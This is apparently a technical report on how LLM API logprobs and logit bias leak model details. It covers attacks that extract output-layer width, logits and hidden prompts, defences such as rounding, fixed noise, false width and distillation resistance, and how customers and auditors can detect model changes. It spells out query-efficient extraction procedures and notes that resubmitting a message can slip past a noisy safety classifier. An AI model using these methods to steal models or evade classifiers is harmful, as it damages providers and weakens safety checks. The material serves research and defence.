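| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard made no difference to the label-only attack, which used 10,000 queries. The models were heavily overfitted, so the figures overstate the risk for a well-trained classifier, but the weakness does not depend on overfitting. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call defences that disguise the scores but leave the labels alone *confidence masking*, and no such defence can stop an attack that needs only labels. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) reports that MemGuard also fails against some attacks that use the scores.

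### Rounding and numerical precision

Suppose a language model API rounds every logprob to the nearest multiple of a step Δ. With Δ = 0.01, the API would return −0.4076 as −0.41. The following estimates for rounding and noise are calculations rather than experimental results.

Rounding probabilities would hide much more than rounding logprobs. In an earlier example, a change in the hidden prompt doubled a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002. To two decimals, both probabilities round to 0.00, but their logprobs round to −9.21 and −8.52, so the change is still obvious. The rest of this analysis assumes the provider rounds logprobs.

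The test for numerical precision looks for a constant *w* that puts all the logprobs from one prediction back on the grid of the model's number format. With Δ = 0.01, each logprob can be off by 0.005 in either direction, so the test has to accept anything that close to the grid. Numbers with no connection to the grid will then often pass by chance:

| Size of logits | BF16 spacing | Unrelated values that pass |
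|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 | 100% |
| 2 to 4 | 0.0156 | 64% |
| 4 to 8 | 0.0313 | 32% |
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 | 16% |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 8% |

For logits between 2 and 4, rounding hides the grid from the existing test. The outsider does not know *w*, and some values of *w* would place the logits between −2 and 2, where BF16 numbers are less than 0.01 apart. Any set of logprobs that spans less than 4 would therefore seem to fit BF16, whatever the real format. If all twenty logits were between 2 and 4, a test designed for the 0.0156 spacing could still find traces of it, because twenty unrelated values would all fit that spacing less than 1% of the time.

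For logits between 16 and 32, the grid can remain visible. Suppose three logits are 20, 19.875 and 19.5, and *w* is 21.012. The API returns −1.01, −1.14 and −1.51, which are 0.13 and 0.37 apart. The true gaps are 0.125 and 0.375, and with twenty logprobs the pattern would be easy to see. To hide it, the provider would need a rounding step of about 0.125, which can change a probability by 6%.

### Rounding and width

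Rounding errors spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 have a standard deviation of Δ/√12, or 0.0029 for Δ = 0.01. The width attack collects the logprobs of *l* tokens for *n* prompts and counts the singular values that are clearly above zero. If the rounding errors are roughly independent, they raise the singular values that should be zero to at most about

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{12}}\left(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{l}\right)$$

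With 5,000 prompts and 5,000 tokens, this limit is 0.41 for Δ = 0.01 and 4.1 for Δ = 0.1. If the last genuine singular value is no larger than this limit, rounding can close the gap that reveals the width.

The outsider could respond by collecting more prompts. When *n* is much larger than *l*, errors alone produce singular values that are all close to (Δ/√12)√*n*. A genuine dimension raises its singular value above that level, so even a weak one would eventually stand out, but only after many more calls. The real limit could be higher because the errors are not fully independent: tokens revealed in the same call share the rounding error of their reference token.

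A caller who can add a finely adjustable logit bias has a more efficient way around rounding. The caller can look for the smallest increase in bias that makes the returned logprob jump to the next multiple of Δ, and use it to work out how far the original value was from the rounding threshold. Each call can halve the remaining uncertainty, so improving the precision from 0.01 to 0.0001 would take about seven calls, provided the service computes the same logits each time.

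### Rounding and change detection

Rounding does little to hide a change in the model, because logprobs naturally vary between identical requests. Suppose an update moves a token's average logprob from −0.410 to −0.413. With Δ = 0.01 and no variation, the API would return −0.41 both before and after. But if individual requests vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the returned values scatter across −0.39, −0.40, −0.41 and so on, and the update changes how often each appears. The average of the returned values stays very close to the average of the unrounded ones. Engineers call this effect *dither* and sometimes add random variation deliberately to produce it.

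Measuring this shift of 0.003 with a standard error of 0.001 would take about 800 requests before the update and 800 after it. Rounding raises each count to only about 817, because rounding errors add very little to the existing variation.

A customer could often see the change even on a perfectly steady service. A shift of 0.003 moves a single logprob across a rounding boundary 30% of the time. If twenty logprobs each shift by that much from random positions between the boundaries, at least one returned value will change 99.9% of the time.

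Rounding to two decimal places would therefore make a model's width or number format harder to measure, and would barely affect customers who monitor the model. It would also do little to stop an attacker who watches for updates.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

If the API adds new random noise with standard deviation σ to each logprob, a caller can repeat the request *N* times and average the results. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of

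$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Reducing the noise from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 10,000 requests. Many purposes need less precision. For example, seeing a BF16 grid with a spacing of 0.125 might only require reducing the noise to 0.02, which takes 25 requests if the underlying logits do not change between requests.

MemGuard, by Jia and colleagues, randomly returns either the true scores or altered ones. If each query got a new random draw, an attacker could send the same record many times and tell which scores were genuine from how often each appeared. Jia and colleagues therefore seeded the random choice with a hash of the input, a fixed scrambled number computed from it, so that the same record always received the same answer. They also rounded the input before hashing it so that a tiny change would not produce a new draw.

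They assumed that the attacker knew the hash function. A language model provider could go further and compute the noise for each token from the prompt and a secret key. The noise would then be the same each time a caller repeated the prompt, so averaging the results would not bring the caller closer to the true value.

The noise must not depend on the other settings in the request. If it changed with the logit bias, for instance, a caller could use biases of 50 and 50.001 to get two different noise draws for the same prompt. Small changes to the prompt are harder to guard against. An extra space makes a new prompt with new noise, but it also changes the logits slightly, so averaging over many such variants would give typical values for the group rather than the exact logits for any one prompt.

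Fixed noise makes the width harder to measure because an outsider can't average it away by repeating a prompt. With σ = 0.1, 5,000 prompts and 5,000 tokens, the limit on the false singular values is about 14, compared with 0.41 for two-decimal rounding. Collecting more prompts could still help the outsider, since each one has its own noise.

The effect on change detection is quite different. Fresh noise of 0.1 would raise the number of requests in the example above from 800 to about 20,800 on each side. Fixed noise would leave it at 800. If a logprob's true average is *μ*₁ before an update and *μ*₂ after it, and the fixed noise is *e*, then

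$$(\mu_2 + e) - (\mu_1 + e) = \mu_2 - \mu_1$$

A customer could therefore still monitor the service by sending the same prompt repeatedly. This would stop working whenever the provider changed the key, because every logprob would move at once, as if someone had replaced the model. Fixed noise would also make it harder to compare the service with a trusted copy, because their logprobs would differ by about 0.1 per token even if the provider were honest.

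Carlini and colleagues tested noise that stayed the same across queries with the same prompt. They added it to logits they had already recovered from GPT-2 and from OpenAI's ada and babbage, then extracted the output matrix again at noise levels from about 0.0001 to 1. They compared the GPT-2 result with the real matrix, and the ada and babbage results with their own noise-free extractions. They expected more noise to make extraction harder and the outputs less useful, but they measured only the extraction error, so the experiment does not show how much noise a provider could add before customers noticed.

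### Giving a model a false width

A provider could also make the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues describe adding extra columns to the output matrix *W*, perpendicular to the existing ones, and feeding them random numbers:

$$z = Wh + W'e$$

*W′* holds the extra columns and *e* is a vector of random noise. The extra columns must be small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged but large enough for their singular values to look genuine. In a demonstration on GPT-2 Small, adding 256 dimensions made the model's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

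The disguise depends on how the software chooses *e*. If it draws new numbers for every response, and the API returns all the logprobs, then two responses to the same prompt differ only by *W′* times the difference between two noise vectors. An outsider could collect such differences, find that they cover 256 dimensions, and subtract 256 from 1,024. If the API returns only a few logprobs at a time, the outsider would assemble each distribution from many calls. Drawing new numbers for every call would then mix different noise into each distribution, and the disguise would fail because the errors would no longer stay within 256 dimensions. Computing *e* from a secret key and the prompt would avoid both problems.

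A false width can only increase the number of dimensions someone measures, so a measurement of 1,024 still shows that the model uses at most 1,024, unless the provider also distorts the logprobs in some other way.

Storing the weights at lower precision does not hide the width. Carlini and colleagues compressed Llama-7B from 16 bits to 8 and to 4, and their attack found the same width with the same number of queries. Rounding the entries of *W* changes the matrix slightly, but it still has *d* columns.

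### Returning fewer logprobs

Truncation leaves the returned values exact but limits how many the caller sees. Returning only the top token's logprob defeats the current precision test, which needs about twenty logprobs from the same prediction. Truncation also weakens prompt inversion, which relies on unlikely tokens. It offers less protection against change detection, since the caller can still track the top token's logprob from day to day.

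If the API still accepts a logit bias, even one logprob can reveal the others. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that returns only the top token's logprob and allows a bias of either 0 or −1. They showed that lowering the logit of some other token *t* by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and that the size of the increase gives the probability of *t*:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\,y - y'} - 1}{1/e - 1}$$

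Here *y* and *y′* are the top token's logprob before and after the bias. In the three-token model from the first section, *y* for "yes" is −0.4076. Lowering the logit of "maybe" by 1 makes *y′* −0.3490. The formula gives 0.090, the probability of "maybe".

This attack takes one query per logit and recovered about 6 bits of precision. The earlier attack on the top five logprobs took a quarter of a query per logit and recovered 23 bits. Returning only the top logprob therefore makes the results much less precise but only quadruples the number of queries.

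Combining the limits with rounding would give more protection than either alone. For a token with a probability of 0.0001, lowering its logit by 1 raises the top logprob by only 0.00006. If the API rounds to 0.01 and the logprob varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, it would take about 1.8 million requests with the bias, and as many without it, to measure that increase with a standard error of a third of its size. Likely tokens would still be easy to measure. For "maybe", the formula gives about 0.092 with rounding, close to the true 0.090. The protection also depends on restricting the bias, because a large positive bias would reveal the rare token's logprob directly.

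### Changing outputs to prevent distillation

Recent work on altered outputs has focused on *distillation*, which means training a student model to imitate a more capable teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone, but logprobs also show the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, describe what they believe is the first defence for language models against distillation from logits. Before returning the logits *Z*, the service multiplies them by a matrix *M*, trained to reduce *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*), the information the logits contain about the input *X* beyond what the correct next token *Y* already provides.

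Training aims to keep the correct token likely and to change the logits so that they push a stand-in student's weights in a different direction than the original logits would. Fang and colleagues report that the method significantly reduced distillation from several models, including the Llama 3 series, while preserving the teacher's accuracy.

Their theorem guarantees only that multiplying by *M* cannot increase *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*). If *M* is invertible, the multiplication does not reduce it either, and a student's owner who worked out *M* could undo the defence. Only a matrix that discards information can reduce *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*), and any practical protection may depend on the attacker not knowing *M*.

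This defence would not hide the model's width either, because the transformed logits are *MWh* and *MW* has as many columns as *W*. A customer could still detect changes as long as the provider kept the same *M*.

Other defences alter the text. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tests paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the teacher's answers at three levels of freedom. Savani et al. (2025) introduced antidistillation sampling, which changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token. It uses a stand-in student to estimate which tokens would make a student worse, and favours those.

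*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) examined antidistillation sampling on school mathematics problems. At settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40%. It also reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 20%, so paying customers would get less accurate answers.

The protection was also easy to weaken. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training raised the student's accuracy significantly without any extra queries. Libon and colleagues point out that researchers had tested defences of this kind only against attackers who asked each question once and trained on the raw answers. MemGuard similarly looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically against it.

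Antidistillation sampling would interfere with honest audits as well. A customer comparing the service's text with a trusted copy of the model would probably find a difference and could wrongly conclude that the service was running a cheaper model.

### The cost to honest users

Customers use confidence values to decide how far to trust an answer. The values are well *calibrated* if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Rounding logprobs to two decimals changes a confidence of 80% by less than half a percentage point. If a question has two possible answers and the service adds noise of 0.1 to each logit, a confidence of 80% will come back as between about 78% and 82% roughly two-thirds of the time.

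Noise can also change which of two answers ranks higher. If their logits differ by *g*, the chance of a reversal is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 reverses 24% of the time, but a gap of 0.5 almost never does. Rounding cannot reverse a ranking, though it can turn a narrow lead into a tie.

Error detection should tolerate even more noise. If the logprobs of right answers average 1 higher than those of wrong answers, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, a right answer has a higher logprob than a wrong one 76.0% of the time. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers this to 75.9%, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers it to 69%.

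Safety classifiers are more sensitive to noise because operators act on fixed thresholds. If a harmful message scores 0.62 and the operator blocks anything above 0.60, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would let the message through 16% of the time. If the noise were redrawn for each request, the sender could resubmit the message until it passed. Adding the same noise each time a message is sent would prevent this, but a harmful message that passed once would then pass every time.

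On these estimates, most users of confidence values need far fewer digits than someone measuring a model's width or number format, so mildly rounding logprobs or adding a little noise to them is a reasonable tradeoff. A defence that alters the most informative values would harm these users more. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes a defence that rewrites the returned logits so that an attacker cannot see which tokens the model was unsure about. In most settings, performance stayed within 3% of the undefended model's. But the defence also hides those tokens from customers who need them to find doubtful answers, and ordinary performance scores would not measure that loss. Attackers and customers could both still estimate the hidden probabilities by querying the model repeatedly, at a higher cost.

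None of these experiments shows how well rounding, noise or a false width would work on a live language model service. Carlini and colleagues simulated their noise offline, and Libon and colleagues used open models. Tramèr and colleagues attacked live classifiers, one of which already rounded its scores to five decimals. They left testing stronger countermeasures on production services to future work.

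## Withholding the signals, and what can still be estimated

A provider can also stop returning a signal, or return it only for some requests. OpenAI has done both with logprobs. Removing a signal blocks some of the methods in the earlier sections but only makes others more expensive. It also takes the signal away from honest customers.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI's API could once return logprobs for the prompt as well as the answer if the caller requested them together with echo, an option that repeated the prompt in the response. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gave about 1,000 lists of logprobs in one call. Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped allowing this combination in 2023 but kept each option available separately. Callers could then get logprobs only for text the model wrote. Researchers lost a simple way to measure the probability a model assigns to text it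 didn't write, which is one way to test whether it has memorised that text.

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack on the output layer, OpenAI also changed its API so that a logit bias still affected which token the model chose, but no longer affected the top logprobs returned. Suppose the three-token model from the first section runs behind such an API, which shows the top two logprobs. A bias of 5 on "maybe" makes the model write "maybe", but the list still shows "yes" at −0.41 and "no" at −1.41.

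If the API reported the original logprob of whatever token the model wrote, a caller could force the model to write each token in turn and read its value. OpenAI prevents this by returning a placeholder of −9999.0 for tokens outside the top 20. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user claims that the company computes the returned logprobs in a separate step that masks these tokens and hides information about special tokens. The masking matches OpenAI's documentation, but the separate step and the hiding of special-token information rest only on this user's claim.

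Google changed its API as well. Carlini and colleagues say only that the change prevents the attack or makes it more expensive.

### Which models still return logprobs

In the broadest count, Chauvin and colleagues tested every endpoint on OpenRouter in 2025. Of 813 endpoints, 710 answered a simple request, and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs when asked. Fireworks and Azure returned five per position, xAI returned eight, and the other providers returned 20. The 23% is a share of endpoints, and several hosts can offer the same open model, so it does not measure the share of models or customers with access.

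All of xAI's available models returned logprobs. This contradicts the ellipse-signature paper, which described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still offering them.

OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are more restricted. According to the same forum thread, none has returned logprobs since the first, o1-preview. But in January 2026, a developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned logprobs with reasoning switched off. The list came back empty when the developer also used structured outputs, which make the answer follow a fixed data format.

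Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. Forum posts are weak evidence of policy because users can mistake a bug for a decision, but these at least show that access to logprobs depended on the mode and other request settings.

| Models | Logprobs at each position | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
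| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series | Up to 20 | 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, reasoning off | Yes, but not with structured outputs | January 2026 |
| xAI's models | 8 | 2025 |
| Open DeepSeek and Mistral models | 5 or 20 at some hosts | 2025 |
| Google's and Anthropic's frontier models | None | 2026 |

The last row is based on a statement by the researchers who designed the test for numerical precision. They wrote that no current frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic exposed logprobs, and gave this as one reason publishing their test posed little risk.

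Access to logprobs can depend as much on the interface as on the model. The same researchers obtained 20 logprobs at a time from Gemini 2.0 Flash. But in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that a request for logprobs through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface failed. A reply on the forum confirmed that this interface did not yet support them.

Customers who need logprobs from OpenAI may have to stay on older models. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that requesting 20 logprobs worked with GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's reference page still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but gives shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for the chat versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. OpenAI's reasoning models generally do not accept a logit bias either.

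A restriction can itself reveal a setting. A user in the GPT-5.2 thread says the API used to reject any top-p value except 0.98, which showed callers the value OpenAI was using.

### Recovering logits from a bias alone

Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding requests that use both logit bias and logprobs. They estimate that combining the two makes their attack ten times cheaper. By that estimate, a ban would have raised the cost of measuring the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths from about $200 and $800 to about $2,000 and $8,000, which a competitor could still afford.

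The attack still works because a caller can use the chosen token to measure the gap between two logits. At temperature zero, the model outputs the token with the highest logit. The caller raises the bias on another token until the model outputs that one instead, and the bias needed equals the gap.

In the three-token model, "yes" has a logit of 2 and "maybe" has 0. Suppose the caller knows only that the gap is less than 10. With a bias of 5 or 2.5 on "maybe", the model writes "maybe". With a bias of 1.25 or 1.875, it writes "yes". After seven tries, the caller knows that the gap is between 1.95 and 2.03.

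Each try halves the range, so narrowing a range of *B* to a width of *ε* takes

$$\log_2 \frac{B}{\varepsilon}$$

calls for each token. With *B* = 100 and *ε* = 0.000001, that is about 27 calls, or 2.7 million for a vocabulary of 100,000. The estimate of 800,000 calls by Finlayson and colleagues, given in the first section, seems to use a base-10 logarithm, which would allow only eight calls per token.

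Searching for one token at a time is wasteful because each answer gives at most one bit. OpenAI's API allowed a bias on up to 300 tokens at once, so an answer could be any of 301 tokens and carry up to 8.2 bits. If the model writes token *k*, the caller learns that

$$z_k + b_k \ge z_j + b_j \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

where *b* is the bias on each token. The caller keeps a range of possible values for each logit and narrows the ranges after every answer.

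The choice of biases matters. Carlini and colleagues first used the middle of each token's range, but tokens with wide ranges then won too often and the others revealed little. They got better results by choosing biases that gave all the tokens a more equal chance of winning:

| Method | Bits of precision | Calls per logit |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens, middle of each range | 15.7 | 5.4 |
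| Many tokens, more equal chances | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The best method is close to the theoretical limit. If the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100, no method can reach 18 bits with fewer than about 3.0 calls per logit.

A precision of 18 bits means an error of about 0.000004, which would be hard to achieve on a live service. If the logits vary by 0.02 between identical requests, the top-ranked token changes at random when two tokens are nearly tied, and the caller has to repeat each request many times to reduce the error below 0.02. Carlini and colleagues used logprobs in their attacks on OpenAI's production models, so those results do not show how well the bias-only method would have worked there.

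The number of calls needed also depends on what the caller already knows. Measuring a width of 4,096 takes about 16.8 million logits, or 62 million calls at 3.7 calls per logit. A caller who already has the model's subspace needs only 4,096 logits for each new distribution, or about 15,000 calls. That subspace would no longer be valid if the provider retrained the output layer.

Removing logit bias completely would block this method, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no other way to recover full distributions. But developers use the setting to ban unwanted words and keep answers in a required format, and researchers use it to imitate fine-tuning without changing the model.

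### Block-lists, rate limits and detection

A provider could replace logit bias with a block-list, which bans tokens but cannot adjust their logits by a chosen amount. Carlini and colleagues say this would prevent their attack and still serve some users who need logit bias. It would prevent the attack only if the provider also controls how the block-list affects logprobs.

Suppose the API returns the top two logprobs and computes them after applying the ban. A caller who bans "yes" in the three-token model sees "no" at −0.31 and "maybe" at −1.31, so "maybe" is 1 below "no". In the original list, "no" was 1 below "yes", so "maybe" is 2 below "yes". With five logprobs, a caller could ban the top four tokens, keep the fifth as a reference and see four more, then repeat down the vocabulary.

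The provider could stop this by computing logprobs before applying the ban. Limiting the block-list to 300 tokens would also help, because a caller would then see only about the top 300 tokens for each prompt, which is too few to measure a width in the thousands.

Providers could also limit requests. The width attack needs at least *d* logits for each prompt, so Carlini and colleagues consider capping the number of biased requests per prompt. If each request reveals five logits, a cap of 819 would hide any width of 4,096 or more. The cap could not depend on the model's real width, or it would reveal that width. The provider would also have to compare queries across accounts, because an attacker can open many accounts. But a system that reacts to other people's queries can expose what those people asked, as described in the section on safeguards.

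Providers could instead look for suspicious patterns of queries. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often found ways around such detectors.

A dishonest provider could also mislead auditors by recognising their monitoring requests and continuing to answer them with the old model, as Chauvin and colleagues describe. It might also store the old model's logprobs and return them after an update. Storing them for every possible prompt would take too much memory, so the provider would probably store only those for short prompts, and auditors could respond by using longer ones. Chauvin and colleagues think that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would.

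Some obstacles to auditing are cheap to overcome. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Logprob tracking needs only one token, so at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, the requirement would raise the annual cost of hourly monitoring from $0.14 to about $1.72.

A more expensive solution is to change the model so that its outputs fill the whole space and no longer reveal the model's width. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the output layer in two, with a non-linear step between the parts and a middle layer wider than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the last matrix would have more than 10 billion entries, compared with 410 million in an ordinary output layer of width 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues point to models that read and write bytes instead of tokens.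 There are only 256 possible bytes, so the output is smaller than the model's width and doesn't reveal it. With either change, a customer with access to logprobs could still detect updates.

### Estimating probabilities from text

Without logprobs or logit bias, a caller can still estimate a probability by counting how often an answer appears. The standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), as given in the first section. For a probability of 0.5, a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 answers, or 20 requests if each returns 128. The estimate is then within 0.01 of the true value about two-thirds of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 9,600 answers.

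Rare tokens need far more answers because the error has to be small compared with the probability itself:

| True probability | Answers for a standard error of 10% of *p* | Answers for a 95% chance of seeing the token once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 299 |
| 0.0001 | about 1 million | about 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 100 million | about 3 million |

The dollar cost rises just as steeply. Chauvin and colleagues' cost estimates use a price of $12 per million output tokens. At that price, excluding prompts, a million one-word answers cost about $12 and 100 million cost about $1,200.

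This matters for prompt inversion, which relies on unlikely tokens. In the experiments on Llama 2 7B, the tokens outside the top 1,000 had an average probability of about 0.00000065. Estimating a probability that small to within 10% would take about 155 million answers, and many of the tokens are even less likely.

A caller who controls the temperature can make rare tokens appear more often. Carlini and colleagues mention this as a possible way to learn logits but did not test it. If a token appears with frequency *f* at temperature *T*, then

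$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = T \ln\frac{f_i}{f_j}$$

At *T* = 2, a token that is normally 10,000 times less likely than the most likely one is only 100 times less likely. The real gain is smaller because thousands of other unlikely tokens also take up a larger share of the answers. Any error in the measured ratio also doubles. OpenAI's reasoning models have often prevented callers from changing the temperature.

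For a reasoning model, counting answers across repeated samples also measures something different from a logprob. A logprob is the log of the next token's probability, given everything written so far. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", the probability of "B" will be close to one even if the model would reach a different conclusion on another attempt. Repeated sampling captures this variation between attempts, so it can better indicate how sure the model is, though it reveals less about the logits.

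Identifying a model or its serving software does not require accurate probabilities. The text-only fingerprints in earlier sections work with far fewer answers because they use prompts that the candidates answer differently.

### Confidence stated in words

A developer without logprobs might ask the model how sure it is. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested whether this gives the same information as logprobs in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. They asked Llama-3-8B multiple-choice questions and had it state a percentage confidence with each answer. They then converted the logprobs of the possible answer letters to probabilities that summed to one, and used the highest as a second measure of confidence.

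To compare the two measures, they used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both measures put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *dᵢ* is the difference between a question's two ranks and *n* is the number of questions. If two measures rank four questions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8.

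Obadinma and Zhu found that the correlation was weak or negative in most cases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the correlations in four comparisons were 0.22, 0.04, 0.01 and −0.07. On medical questions from MedMCQA, they were −0.15, 0.31, 0.00 and 0.01. Average confidence hardly changed between comparisons on the same dataset, so the wide spread in correlations suggests that the individual values are unreliable.

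The two measures had fairly similar averages on these two datasets, but on a third, StrategyQA, stated confidence averaged 43% while the logprob-based measure averaged 92%. A developer who switched from one measure to the other would have to choose new thresholds for each kind of question. But the comparison covers only one small model and one way of asking, and newer models may do better.

Stated confidence also depends heavily on instructions. Obadinma and Zhu added short phrases to prompts, including system prompts. Llama-3-8B normally stated an average confidence of 87% on the test questions. Adding "Please provide a low confidence score" reduced this to 37% in one set of tests and 26% in another, while adding "Be overconfident" raised it to 96% and 100%, respectively.

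This sensitivity could reveal a change in an operator's hidden instructions. Suppose stated confidence varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 50 questions before the change and 50 after it, the difference in average confidence has a standard error of 3 points. A rise in the average from 87% to 96% would be three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. Asking the same questions both times would probably make the test more sensitive.

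Stated confidence would be less useful for identifying a model. Obadinma and Zhu found that the models rarely stated a confidence below 50%. If a model only says 80%, 90% or 95%, each figure carries at most 1.6 bits of information, compared with up to 6.7 bits if it could give any whole number from 0 to 100. Obadinma and Zhu did not try to fingerprint a deployment, and none of the fingerprinting methods described earlier relies on stated confidence.

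Attackers without logprobs can use a model's stated confidence to guide their edits. Obadinma and Zhu adapted Textfooler, an attack that normally uses a classifier's probabilities. Their version deletes each word of a question in turn, records how the stated confidence changes, and replaces the most influential words with synonyms. Across Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, it lowered average confidence by 5.8 points. Another attack, which tried random substitutions, swaps and deletions, lowered it by 7.6 points. The attacks allowed different edits, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that stated confidence is a poor guide to which words matter.

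An outsider can also measure how often a model abstains. If an operator tells the model to answer "I don't know" more readily, the share of such answers to a fixed set of questions should rise. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 15% by three standard errors would take about 780 answers from each version. The outsider still wouldn't know the cause, because a new model could abstain more often under the same instructions.

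### What customers lose

Losing logprobs affects developers most directly. The developer who reported the empty lists from GPT-5.1 and 5.2 wanted a cheap confidence score for classification labels. Asking for each label ten times would cost about ten times as much, and if the model chose the right label 90% of the time, the estimate of that rate would still have a standard error of 9.5 percentage points.

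Without logprobs, auditors can still detect updates with border inputs, although these cost a little more than logprob tracking and do not work on every endpoint. Losing the subspace and ellipse checks is worse because they need logprobs for thousands of tokens, including many that would almost never appear in the model's output.

### Auditability and secrecy

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should accept the exposure because its benefits outweigh the harm. It lets customers detect updates and auditors check a model without seeing its weights. They consider the harm small, since knowing the width of a rival's model does not improve one's own. Full distributions can help people copy a model or recover hidden prompts, but in their view these threats were already known and the new methods only made the attacks more efficient.

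That last argument now looks weaker, because the prompt inverter PILS later used the same subspace to read many steps of an answer efficiently, which let it recover far more prompts.

Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences from the theft of one layer, but they worry that someone will extend the attack to other layers. They also note that OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for keeping the details of GPT-4 secret.

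Exposing a few top logprobs is less contentious than exposing full distributions. Customers can detect model updates from the top logprobs alone, while the attack that estimates a model's width needs thousands of values for each prompt. In 2024, OpenAI kept the top logprobs available but stopped callers from using a bias to see the rest. Withholding all logprobs for reasoning models abandons that compromise by removing the top logprobs too.

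The case for withholding the signals is weakest for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so the host has little to protect except its own changes, such as compression or a hidden prompt, and its customers want to check for those changes. Chauvin and colleagues hope customers will demand logprobs from these hosts in particular.

A provider could also give logprobs only to vetted auditors. Competitors would have no access, but customers would have to wait for an auditor to report a change they could otherwise have found themselves. The provider would also know which requests came from auditors and could send those to a better model than customers get.

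Auditors could check for this by buying ordinary access under another name. If their logprobs give "yes" a probability of 0.50, between 48% and 52% of 2,500 answers from the ordinary account should be "yes" in about 95% of such tests. A substitute model with a probability of 0.55 would almost always fail, but one with a probability of 0.51 would usually pass. Using many different prompts would make small differences easier to detect.
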